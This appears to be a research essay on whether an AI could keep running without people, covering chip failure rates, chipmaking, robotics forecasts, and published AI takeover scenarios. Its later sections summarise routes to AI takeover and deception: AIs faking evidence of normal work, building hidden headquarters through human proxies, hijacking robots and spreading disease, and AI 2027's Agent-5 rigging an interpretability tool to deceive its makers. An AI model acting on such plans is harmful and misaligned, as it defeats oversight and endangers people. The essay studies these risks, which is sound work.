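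Much of the trouble came from a manufacturing weakness rather than ageing silicon. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes an unexpected wave of failures, starting in 2016, to corrosion in a small resistor on the circuit boards. GPUs that ran hotter or worked harder failed more often. According to Goedecke's reading of the laboratory's survival curves, over 95 per cent of the GPUs in the coolest part of each cabinet were still working after three years, and after six years the share in that part was above 90 per cent in the best positions and above 60 per cent in the worst.

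*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also uses data from Titan but is much more pessimistic. It assumes that the world loses 30 per cent of its computing power each year, because Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Losses at that rate would leave only 34 per cent of the chips after three years, which is hard to reconcile with the survival curves. The 2.8-year average would be too low if it covered only the chips that failed, because it would leave out those that kept working.

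The only records for modern AI chips are of interruptions. Llama 3's training stopped 148 times for a faulty GPU and 72 times for a fault in GPU memory. (The Llama 3 report gives the first group as 30.1 per cent of all interruptions, which doesn't match the count, but the counts for all causes do add up to its total of 419.) Those 220 faults occurred among roughly 16,000 GPUs in 54 days, a rate of about 9 faults per 100 GPUs a year.

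Meta's later run had a lower rate. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs, and attributed 30.3 per cent of them to GPU memory or faulty GPU computation. If each server held eight GPUs, these GPU-related interruptions would amount to about 3 per cent of the chips in a year. Including every fault in devices attached to the servers' internal connections, which included GPUs and storage drives, would raise the figure to 5 per cent. Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement in GPU computation to work on particular faults and to removing malfunctioning GPUs quickly.

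A GPU can fail and interrupt work without needing to be replaced. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 new Nvidia GPUs in which the drivers reported ten GPU failures in 55 days. Nvidia's guidance for those error codes was to restart the program in two cases and to reset the GPU or reboot the server in the other eight. Counting every failure as a dead chip would imply a loss of 13 per cent a year, which is probably too high, though a fault that keeps coming back may still require replacing the part. *Leto* (2026), a paper on resuming training after a fault, cites two estimates of how often a restart on the same hardware is enough: 22.7 per cent of failures at the Chinese company ByteDance, and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs.

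Faults also cluster in a few bad machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for over half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. In Meta's later run, 37 cases of corrupted calculations came from seven servers, and finding those servers took from hours to days. If operators removed the faulty machines, the rest might fail less often. Newer chips may be more fragile, though. *Leto* cites a study in which the H100, the A100's successor, had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU, possibly because it has more memory.

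### Broken chips and outdated chips

Companies have good reasons to replace chips that still work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how long a chip design stays in use for training the largest AI models. For five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years from the chip's release to the publication of the last such model trained on it. The V100 came out in 2018 for about $10,000. By March 2026, a second-hand one cost about $60.

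For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 of these cast-offs, along with used motherboards and processors, and ran AI models on them for a year. They stress-tested the chips first, rejected the weak ones and kept 10 per cent extra as spares. The cluster could run a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and would cost about $22,000 at 2026 prices. A new server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips costs about $600,000.

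The old chips are cheap to buy, but their electricity bills are high. When running the 70-billion-parameter model on an average grid, the cluster produced over 40 times the carbon emissions per unit of text that current hardware would. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains why this inefficiency leads data centres to retire chips that still work. A company with a fixed supply of electricity can earn several times as much by using it for newer chips, and an old chip is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for. Investors disagree about how quickly chips lose their value. Fortune (2025) reported that in late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused technology companies of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of their chips over too many years.

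Obsolescence would matter little to an AI that had lost its human workforce, because nobody would be selling better chips. The AI would keep its old chips running for as long as they worked and it could power them. Estimates based on when companies write off or replace their chips therefore understate how long the AI could last. The chips' high power consumption would still be a problem, especially if the AI were running on a few solar panels.

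### A shrinking stock of chips

The 9 per cent figure from Llama 3 can serve as a trial rate for permanent chip losses. An AI that started with 10 million chips, lost 9 per cent of its remaining chips each year and could not make or repair any would have 10 million × 0.91^*t* left after *t* years. It would lose half of them in a little over seven years and have about 3.9 million left after ten.

The number of copies the AI can run need not fall as fast if its software becomes more efficient. Let *f* be the share of chips lost each year and *g* the yearly gain in software efficiency. Each year the number of copies is multiplied by

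(1 + *g*)(1 − *f*)

and it grows while this is more than 1, which means while *g* is greater than *f*/(1 − *f*). With *f* = 0.09, the AI needs a gain of about 10 per cent a year to stay level. The table gives the results for four possible loss rates.

| Basis for the loss rate | Chips lost each year | Chips left after ten years | Yearly software gain needed to stay level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory and computation faults in Salpekar and colleagues | 3% | 7.4 million | 3% |
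| GPU and memory faults in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 9% | 3.9 million | 10% |
| IBM's lower rate (2% a month) in *ReviveMoE*, with no repairs | 22% | 0.9 million | 27% |
| Assumption in *GATE* | 30% | 0.3 million | 43% |

If the software improved by 20 per cent each year and the AI lost 9 per cent of its chips each year, it would have 2.4 times as many copies after ten years. But if the software stopped improving after five years, the number of copies would rise by 55 per cent in that time, then fall to slightly below its starting level by the tenth year and keep falling.

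Only the faults behind these rates were measured. The 10 million chips and the software gains are assumptions. So is treating every fault as a permanent loss, which probably makes the first two rates too high for the GPUs themselves. The calculation also leaves out failures of power supplies, storage, network cables, electricity and cooling, which would increase the losses. The loss rate would also vary over time, since Titan's failures clustered at particular ages.

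The same arithmetic narrows the gap between AI Impacts and Byrnes. If chips fail at a steady rate, an average life of five to seven years implies a yearly loss of roughly 14 to 20 per cent. That is higher than the rate implied by Meta's records, but possible in a data centre that nobody maintains. At a loss of 9 per cent a year, a typical chip would not last Byrnes's "decades", but nearly 600,000 out of 10 million would still be working after 30 years, and Byrnes's AI needed only one to start. Keeping the chips cool and free of dust might save more. Nobody has tested modern AI chips for that long, so a slow form of wear could still destroy the remaining chips much earlier.

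### Could a chip industry be simpler?

To last indefinitely, an AI would eventually have to make new chips. Byrnes argued that it could do so with a far simpler industry than today's, because human companies have designed theirs to be cheap rather than simple. His example was electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns with a fine beam of electrons instead of printing them with light. In his view, it gives finer detail than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and the machines are vastly easier to build. They are also extremely slow, but an AI in no hurry could fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them.

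Electron beams can draw finer lines, and chipmakers already use them to make masks, the master patterns that lithography machines print from. Once a mask is drawn, a fab can print it on thousands of wafers. Without masks, a beam has to trace the whole pattern on every wafer.

The time an electron beam takes to write a pattern is the charge needed per unit of area, multiplied by the area and divided by the beam current. The values here are illustrative, but within the usual range for such machines. A 30-centimetre wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres, and the beam might have to write on half of it. If the coating needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and the current is 10 nanoamperes, one layer takes about 41 days. A stronger current would be faster but would blur the pattern, because electrons repel each other.

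An EUV machine can print over 100 wafers an hour, so matching it would take about 100,000 single-beam machines. Byrnes's "millions" is about right for replacing a few dozen of today's best machines, but the AI would not need that much output. Assuming 20 layers per chip and 30 working chips per wafer, one single-beam machine working without a break would make about 13 chips a year. Replacing the 900,000 chips lost in the first year of the example above would therefore take about 67,000 machines. Multi-beam machines, which mask makers already use, are much faster but also much more complicated, so they lose some of the simplicity that Byrnes wanted.

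Older technology may be a better route. TSMC made the V100 without EUV, using a process several generations behind its best, and Cao and colleagues showed that V100s can still run a fairly large language model. An AI could draw its masks with electron beams and print the chips with ordinary ultraviolet light. This would avoid both ASML's most difficult machines and the warehouses, but it would use more electricity.

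With either method, the AI would still have to purify silicon, grow crystals, deposit and etch each layer, and make memory chips to go with the processors. Tom's Hardware describes years of work to get those steps working together. A slow lithography machine would make that harder, because each experiment would take months to show a result. Byrnes is probably right that one of the industry's hardest machines to build has a simpler substitute.

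## Forecasts of AI that no longer needs people

Even with simpler chipmaking machines, an AI would need a great many robots to run them. There are only forecasts of when it might have those robots, and they differ widely. In a debate published in Asterisk magazine in June 2026, Cotra and Lee estimated when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Cotra thought this would more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee put the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. Lee's median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent.

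Cotra expects AI to automate its own research first. In a Planned Obsolescence post on adequacy, parity and supremacy, she guessed that within a couple of years AI systems would be able to do some AI research without people. A couple of years later they would matter more than people to that research, and within another year people would only slow it down. The resulting AIs could learn mining, electrical engineering or chipmaking from far fewer examples than today's systems need. The main remaining work would be to install them in enough places and build enough machines for them to operate.

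That timetable leaves about half of her ten years for the physical work. Cotra thinks this could be enough because the AI industry is keen to automate. In her January essay in Planned Obsolescence, she doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the industry's adoption of AI by more than a couple of years once AIs could do the work. AI companies could also try to take over the work of suppliers that moved too slowly.

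Lee disagreed mostly about this second half. According to Cotra, he had written that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But he thought no robot was close to having all of a person's physical abilities. He expected that after the first prototype that did, it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable robots that were easy to repair.

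### Minds or hands

Companies already make robots with arms, legs and cameras. Cotra thought they produce thousands or tens of thousands a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, assumed about 10,000. Both numbers are rough, and they count robots built, not robots doing useful work. Cotra and Lee agreed that today's humanoids are not very useful, but they gave different reasons.

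Cotra suspected the main problem is the robots' software, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. If so, a better AI could make good use of bodies that factories can already build. Lee thought the bodies also fall short, especially the hands. He said dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

Rodney Brooks makes the case about hands in much more detail in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Brooks is a roboticist who began building humanoids at MIT in 1992, and his companies have made several families of robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He writes that a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a film from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers numb her fingertips,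 she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

Figure and Tesla train their humanoid robots on video of people doing tasks. Brooks thinks this leaves out essential information, because video records how hands move but not what they feel. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text by building on long experience of capturing and storing them, but nobody has comparable methods for touch. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks also says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

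Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why they should not back humanoids instead. His match example also partly supports Cotra. The woman did light the match, because she could see what she was doing, still had feeling in the rest of her hand, and kept trying. A quarter of human speed might be enough for an AI running a factory for its own purposes. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned another possible reply, that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with sensors that people lack, as self-driving cars do with radar.

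Having a person operate a robot by remote control is a rough test of whether the robot is limited by its software or its body. If the person can do the job, the body is good enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but say that surgical robots under human control can be gentler and more precise than human hands. One surgical robot peeled a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. This suggests that better software would help a lot, although the egg example comes from a paid advertisement and surgical robots are specialised machines.

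Humanoids do less well on the same test. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimated from videos that robots taught by remote operators are precise to about one to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels but not for plugging a cable into a server. The operators cannot feel what the robot touches and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. The imprecision may therefore be partly due to the controls rather than the hands, so the test does not settle what humanoids can do.

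Brooks repeated his doubts in January 2026, calling some of the excitement about humanoids "downright delusional" and saying that the small ones were too weak to carry much or to support an elderly person (quoted in New Savanna, 2026). He had already predicted, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", about when Cotra's ten years end. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. If robotic touch still needs new ideas, that would put such demonstrations between 2036 and 2046. But his time scales are based on research done by people, and Cotra expects AI to be doing most of the research by then.

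### Robots that keep working

Lee also wants robots that last. He contrasted a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days.

Lee's caution comes partly from his experience with a much simpler machine, the delivery robot. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's robots, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunch to people at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee could not say exactly why, but he suspected a mixture of repairs, the human labour needed to look after the robots, and thin profits.

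Lee drew a similar lesson from self-driving cars. About ten years ago, he said, Waymo's driverless-car software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate to 99.99 per cent. Reaching that level turned out to be very hard because it means making a hundred times fewer mistakes. A robot that performs 1,000 actions a day would fail ten times a day at 99 per cent and once every ten days at 99.99 per cent. Brooks expects the profits of driverless cars to depend on how often a person has to intervene. Although Waymo's technology now works, Lee thinks the company will need years to build enough cars and get permission to run them.

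Cotra asked Lee whether forecasters should extrapolate robot production, as they do for solar panels, if it were doubling every year and everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones. Lee agreed that growth in output and falls in cost are fairly predictable once they start, but he did not think that durability was predictable in the same way.

The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. If factories make 10,000 robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth. But if each robot lasts only a week, fewer than 100,000 will be working at any moment in the tenth year. Robots could repair each other, but that helps only if a repair takes less work than the repaired robot can do before it breaks again.

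Lee also doubts that companies will want to replace the last human workers. For most tasks, a simpler robot bolted to the floor can do 90 per cent of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it parts. This argument is about profit, and an AI that had lost its human workers could run its robots at a loss, but it would have to start with the robots people had already bought.

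### What chip workers know

Robots with good hands would still need the skill to use them. Lee imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. This unwritten skill is called tacit knowledge. Rapidus faces a milder form of the problem as it works out its own recipes.

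A delay of decades could be fatal to an AI. An AI that lost 9 per cent of its chips each year, the trial rate used earlier, would have only about 15 per cent left if it took twenty years to restart the fabs.

Cotra had two answers. Companies might already have trained AIs to do what the Taiwanese workers do, because automating that work would be profitable. Or the AIs might be clever enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

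Lee wasn't sure that a fab without people would be profitable. It would save some salaries, but he asked whether it would run dramatically faster. He supposed that most routine tasks in fabs were already automated and that people were there mainly to fix machines. Cotra and Collier replied that the profit would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can easily supply, and plans to make chips in the United States face a shortage of trained workers. Lee accepted that more fabs would be profitable, but said that what is scarce might be tacit knowledge, which is the hardest part of the job to automate. He added that he didn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view.

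Another problem Collier raised for Cotra is that fabs depend on thousands of inputs from other industries, and many of those suppliers have much less reason to train an AI in their craft. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, just as AI systems learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time by training on a very broad range of text. But that text was already on the internet, and there is no similar store of recorded physical work, especially not of how the work feels to do.

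Lee's thought experiment removes all the experts in a single day, whereas Cotra assumes that AIs will have worked alongside them for years. Both could be right. A sudden loss of people in 2026 might close the chip factories for decades, but the same loss in 2036 might not if companies had spent the intervening years teaching machines what the workers know.

### How many people an AI still needs

AI might come to need very few people before it can do without them altogether. Cotra and Lee both found this weaker milestone useful, and Lee did not object to Cotra's guess that AI needs tens of millions of people today. Cotra worries that the number could fall to thousands or hundreds, at which point a small group of coerced or willing helpers would be enough.

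Cotra asked Lee to imagine millions of robots doing nearly all the physical work, with only thousands of people handling the awkward tasks that remained. Lee doubted that the number of people needed would fall that far, because those tasks are spread across the world. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the machinery jams. Other people have to climb telephone poles, cut timber and crawl under buildings to connect cables. He did not know whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions, but he was confident it would be more than thousands.

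A simple calculation shows how much automation Cotra's scenario requires. If supporting AI now takes *W* full-time workers and machines take over a share *a* of their work, the work left over would occupy

*W*(1 − *a*)

people. With *W* = 30 million, which is only one reading of "tens of millions", automating 99 per cent leaves 300,000 people. Getting down to 3,000 takes 99.99 per cent. Those are the two percentages that Lee used for Waymo, and the company needed many years to get from one towards the other. The formula is also too generous, because it lets one person do a few minutes' work in Chile and the next few in Taiwan. If 50,000 sites each needed one person on hand, 3,000 people would not be enough.

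The kind of people matters as well as the number. The people in Lee's earpiece society would need no expertise. He thought such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, but that it would still take tens of millions of people. He pointed out that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use humanoids that broke down every week and keep replacing them. If he's right, the period in which an AI needed only a thousand people would be short, because robots could by then nearly replace them.

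### Factories that build factories

Some researchers expect physical industry to expand much faster than Lee expects. In the past, more machines were of limited use without more people to work them. If AI and dexterous robots could replace nearly all skilled labour, factories could build more factories, power plants and robots without waiting for workers, and the industrial base would keep doubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an "industrial explosion".

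One forecast includes a rough calculation of the profits from humanoid robots. A humanoid cost about $100,000 when the forecast was written. Because it could work almost without a break, it might do $250,000 worth of work a year, five times as much as an employee earning $50,000. After $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and wear, it would pay for itself in less than six months. If the owners put all the profits into more robots, the number of robots could double about twice a year.

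The result depends heavily on the robot working almost all the time at human speed, which Lee questions. If it did only as much work as one employee, it would earn $25,000 a year after costs and need four years to pay for itself, so a robot that wore out in three years would never pay for itself.

In another example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves and that three-quarters of them are doing so at any time. The stock of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. This is far slower, but it would still multiply the stock sixteenfold in a decade.

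80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites economic modelling by Epoch AI in which the economy's output would grow by about 30 per cent a year if a general-purpose robot able to replace a human worker cost less than $10,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to get cheaper as solar panels did, by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever made doubles. They assume that a robot costs $100,000 and that 100,000 have been made so far. On those assumptions, the price would reach $10,000 only after companies had made nearly 130 million robots, most of which somebody would have to buy at higher prices.

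Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests a way to get through this stage quickly. He told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that a rich company with a superintelligent AI could buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, much as governments converted factories in wartime. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car plants, which make about 90 million cars a year, could instead make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. At the low end of that range, they would make more than 130 million robots in less than a year and a half.

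In Kokotajlo's plan, the company would first pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. They would need no training in construction, because an AI would watch through their phones and tell them where each part went. Robots would gradually take over most of the work, and growth would speed up again. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also describes AI-directed human labour as the first phase of the industrial explosion, before machines that can copy themselves.

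Phone coaching would help with a shortage of experts if the AI knew what the experts know. It would not reduce the number of workers, and at first would probably increase it. Until the robots arrived, an AI might have a great deal of control over people but would be no closer to surviving without them.

The plan would also be very conspicuous. In a comment on his earlier article in Understanding AI, Lee argued that officials would want to know what a large robot factory was for before they approved it, and that workers would become suspicious and report it. But Kokotajlo imagines governments and companies wanting the robots because they fear a rival country will build them first, so the permits would be easy to get.

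Almost all of this reasoning assumes that robots can already replace people. 80,000 Hours says that most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that such robots will not exist. So the growth models cannot settle the dispute between Cotra and Lee, but they suggest that if Cotra is right about robots' minds and bodies, Lee's estimate of a further 10 to 20 years for manufacturing could be too long.

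### Living machines

These writers use biology to set a lower limit on doubling times. Kokotajlo notes that grass can double in a few weeks with sunlight and a little water, and algae in hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that fruit flies, which have brains, limbs and senses, can double their total mass in less than a week. These examples show that physics allows very fast copying. But flies don't have to make computer chips, and nobody knows how to design a machine that builds itself as a fly does.

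Cotra thinks an AI might skip conventional robots and go straight to small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which it would develop by directing people and robots in laboratory research. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, an online essay, proposed larger machines made from masses of fast-breeding creatures like fruit flies. The creatures would merge and change form, as a caterpillar does, into working "biorobots" that needed no worldwide supply chain.

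Lee accepted that enough clever AI would probably find a way to do without people, but thought it might take a new kind of technology and decades of development. He compared robots to aeroplanes, which outdo birds in some respects, although nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and is as efficient as a bird. Similarly, a robot's finger doesn't heal when it is cut. Kokotajlo drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, because planes are extremely useful even though they can't repair themselves as birds do. Lee has the stronger argument about self-sufficient AI, because planes rely on people to repair them.

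### What would change their minds

These forecasts are weak evidence. They record what a few well-informed people believe about something that has never happened, and small changes in method can shift them a lot. Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 when he published *AI 2027*, but it moved to 2029 within months, partly because he and his colleagues had improved their model. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the time until a forecaster's median date when that date is only a few years away. Lee said that it was hard to put a number on his view. Brooks, at least, confirms in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that he will publicly review his forecasts every 1 January, including the one about humanoids.

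Cotra and Lee also said what they would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to know why robots lack good hands, and whether somebody could build an excellent one for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle would be cost, which mass production might reduce. She would also like graphs of how fast robotic hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. Recent Google DeepMind videos of robots coping with small changes in their surroundings encouraged her. If that technology made no progress, she would push back her dates for the robot route, but not for the biological one.

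Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do, and especially how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. He said very cheap and reliable robots could do most tasks even with clumsy hands, perhaps after people had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. He would therefore conclude from a rapid rise in the number of humanoids that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

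Cotra and Lee would disagree about what it meant if, by 2029, specialised robots had taken over many more jobs in fabs and power stations but companies still made few humanoids. Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficient AI, because machines would be doing more of the work that keeps AI running. Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Settling the disagreement would require finding out the minimum number of people those fabs and power stations still needed to run. Cotra has proposed tracking that number over time, starting with how automated TSMC is today.

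## Scenarios in which people keep doing the physical work

Cotra and Lee disagree about when machines could take over from the people who keep AI running. Other writers have described scenarios for what an AI could do before then. If every step in a scenario is possible and prepares for the next, a route to disaster exists.

A possible route can still be very unlikely. If a route has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole route has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. The outcome may still be likely, because other routes can lead to it. Ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give about a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Nobody knows the real percentages or how many routes there are.

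In the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND called forecasts of extinction by AI "prophecies" because they all depend on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would unfold. Scenarios also depend on such assumptions, but readers can at least see what they are.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

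Vermeer led a study that RAND published in May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, since even a few thousand survivors might eventually revive the species.

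Researchers have examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the planet. Launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and live in so many places. The researchers found disease harder to dismiss. An illness that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but they thought a combination of diseases could be deadlier. The AI's main difficulty would be reaching communities that shut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. To use them, an AI would have to get factories to make enormous quantities without international monitors finding out.

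From these cases the team drew four requirements. To cause extinction, an AI would need to:

- have extinction as its objective
- control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed
- keep going without people to maintain it.

The last requirement resembles AI Impacts' argument that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone. AI Impacts thinks the AI would lose what it wanted power for, whereas Vermeer's team thinks it would stop working before it could find and kill all the survivors. In the disease scenario, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the infrastructure that AI runs on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

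Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of the four capabilities would fail, but the heating scenario may be an exception. The Sociable lists the minimum capabilities for that scenario as large-scale chemical production, concealment and the objective itself. The list omits survival without human maintainers, plausibly because the gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, so the planet would keep heating after the AI had stopped. An AI that did not care about its own survival might therefore cause extinction without robots, if it could get people to run the chemical plants. The RAND team called the heating scenario a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but could not see clearly what an AI would contribute to it.

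Extinction is also an extremely high threshold. A nuclear war that killed billions of people would not meet RAND's test, but the harm would still be unprecedented. One online reader suggested asking sceptics for the largest number of people they think an AI could kill, which would get a more useful answer than asking whether it could kill everyone.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, replied to the RAND study a month after it came out, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that RAND had no reason to assume that a superintelligent AI would limit itself to three methods. Its more important objection was that people who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone they want to rule.

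The Observatory's example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' roughly nine million people, or about one in 8,000. The country then surrendered to Germany. An AI might likewise take control by showing enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. It could also spread false stories that discouraged people from resisting, or steal money and hire people to do whatever it needed. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

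The Rotterdam figure leaves out the German troops who had already invaded and were there to occupy the country after it surrendered. An AI that threatened a city would also need soldiers, police or armed drones to enforce its orders afterwards. The example does show that a conqueror need not do its subjects' work, since most Dutch people went on running their farms, power stations and offices under the occupation.

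A commenter accused the Observatory of changing the terms of the argument, because losing control of an AI would not make nuclear weapons any deadlier. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order some of its subjects to kill the others, or to build weapons for an invented reason, and that an AI would have billions of years to do it. The point about orders is convincing, but the point about time assumes that the AI's control would last. An AI that relied on human chipmakers would have to keep them working throughout, and would lose much of its computing power within a decade or two if they stopped. It could wait for as long as people obeyed it, or until robots could replace them.

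The Observatory also criticised RAND for assuming that an AI would need capable robots to carry out a biological attack when it could hire people instead. But The Sociable reports that the RAND team would accept either robots or human help, so the two sides are closer on this point than the criticism suggests. They differ much more over what to study. RAND looked for a way an AI could kill everyone and found that this would usually require an AI that could run without people. The Observatory thinks an AI would try to gain control first, and RAND did not test whether it could.

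### A population with no bodies

Holden Karnofsky made a more detailed case for control in 2022, in Cold Takes. He imagines several hundred million AI copies, each about as able as a person working remotely. They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one. He considers what would happen if they all worked together to overthrow humanity, without arguing that they would want to.

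At first, the AIs would act physically through people and through machines that people had built. They could operate robots and military equipment remotely, or make a deal with a government. They could also recruit human allies by giving them valuable inventions or ways of making money, and ask them to buy property in return. Karnofsky calls this property an "AI headquarters", where the AIs could run servers, do research and later build factories and robots. People would own it on paper, so the authorities might see only a successful company. Without a headquarters, the AIs could stay on their owners' servers for a while and fake evidence that they were doing their normal work.

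Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as individual AIs caught stealing or lying. But he compares the situation to the period before a revolution, when most people who want to revolt avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can act together. By the time people understood the threat, the headquarters might have enough weapons and allies to make attacking it dangerous, as many small countries do today.

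How large a population could such a headquarters hold? Karnofsky suggests that a huge one could live in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. His own numbers make it possible to check this. He assumed that each copy needs about 10^14 calculations per second. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in *AI 2027*, credit one Nvidia H100 chip with 10^15 calculations per second at most, of which software uses about 40 per cent, and their data centres draw about 0.8 kilowatts per chip. One chip could then run

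0.4 × 10^15 ÷ 10^14 = 4 copies.

A headquarters with 10,000 copies would need 2,500 chips and about 2 megawatts of electricity, which an ordinary industrial site could use without attracting much attention. One with 100 million copies would need 25 million chips and 20 gigawatts, the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would reduce both the number of chips and the electricity needed, but Karnofsky took his figure for each copy from the low end of a forecast whose central estimate was ten times as high.

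So a small expert workforce of AIs could hide, but a population of AIs the size of a country's would have to run openly, in data centres that people built and paid for because they thought the AIs were working for them. Karnofsky considers this the more likely case, because companies would want as many useful AIs as they could get. If people were more cautious and ran only a few, he fears that one AI could break into some servers, make money and rent many more. In both cases the AIs' early growth depends on people selling them electricity and computers.

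### Hijacked robots or years of trust

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a much quicker route. One person releases a capable AI agent that has no safeguards. The agent steals money online, as North Korea does, and copies itself to data centres in different places. It then hijacks humanoid robots that people have bought for warehouses, factories and homes, and uses them to spread disease. Once people can no longer resist, the agent gradually rebuilds the infrastructure it needs, which could take much longer than a human lifetime.

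The first part depends on robots being common and easy to hijack. They are not common yet, but RAND has warned in a separate paper that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In the same paper, RAND says existing security practices could reduce the risk if companies applied them properly.

The second part is harder to believe. Spreading a disease might take few robots, but restoring a power grid and restarting mines and fabs would take many. The AI may also not have time to do this "gradually", since its chips would be wearing out and its electricity may already have failed. It would be in the position Byrnes described, with salvaged chips and solar panels, and its recovery would depend on his being right about how little an AI needs to start again. Hendrycks and colleagues call the scenario a simplified baseline and say that other plans might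 rely less on robots.

In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the AI waits much longer before turning on people. Agent-5, a superintelligent system, convinces its makers and the US government that it is safe. Its evidence includes a rigged tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely shows Agent-5's own thoughts to be harmless. Rivals who use Agent-5 overtake people who refuse to rely on it.

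Agent-5 delays its attack because people still have nuclear weapons and more physical power, and might stop it for good if it attacked too early. It would lose very little by starting to colonise space a few years late, so it builds up robots first. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes that the young robot economy depends on human mines and on goods from the human economy. Some people even earn money by collecting old equipment for scrap. The AI kills people only after its robots no longer need them.

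The agent in *Superintelligence Strategy* needs very little trust, but it has to survive alone from the day it attacks. Agent-5 keeps people at work until it has replaced them, though it needs extraordinary trust to do so. Kokotajlo and Lifland also doubt that an AI in this position would escape from its data centre, because somebody might eventually notice. If it stays, its makers will keep supplying its chips and electricity.

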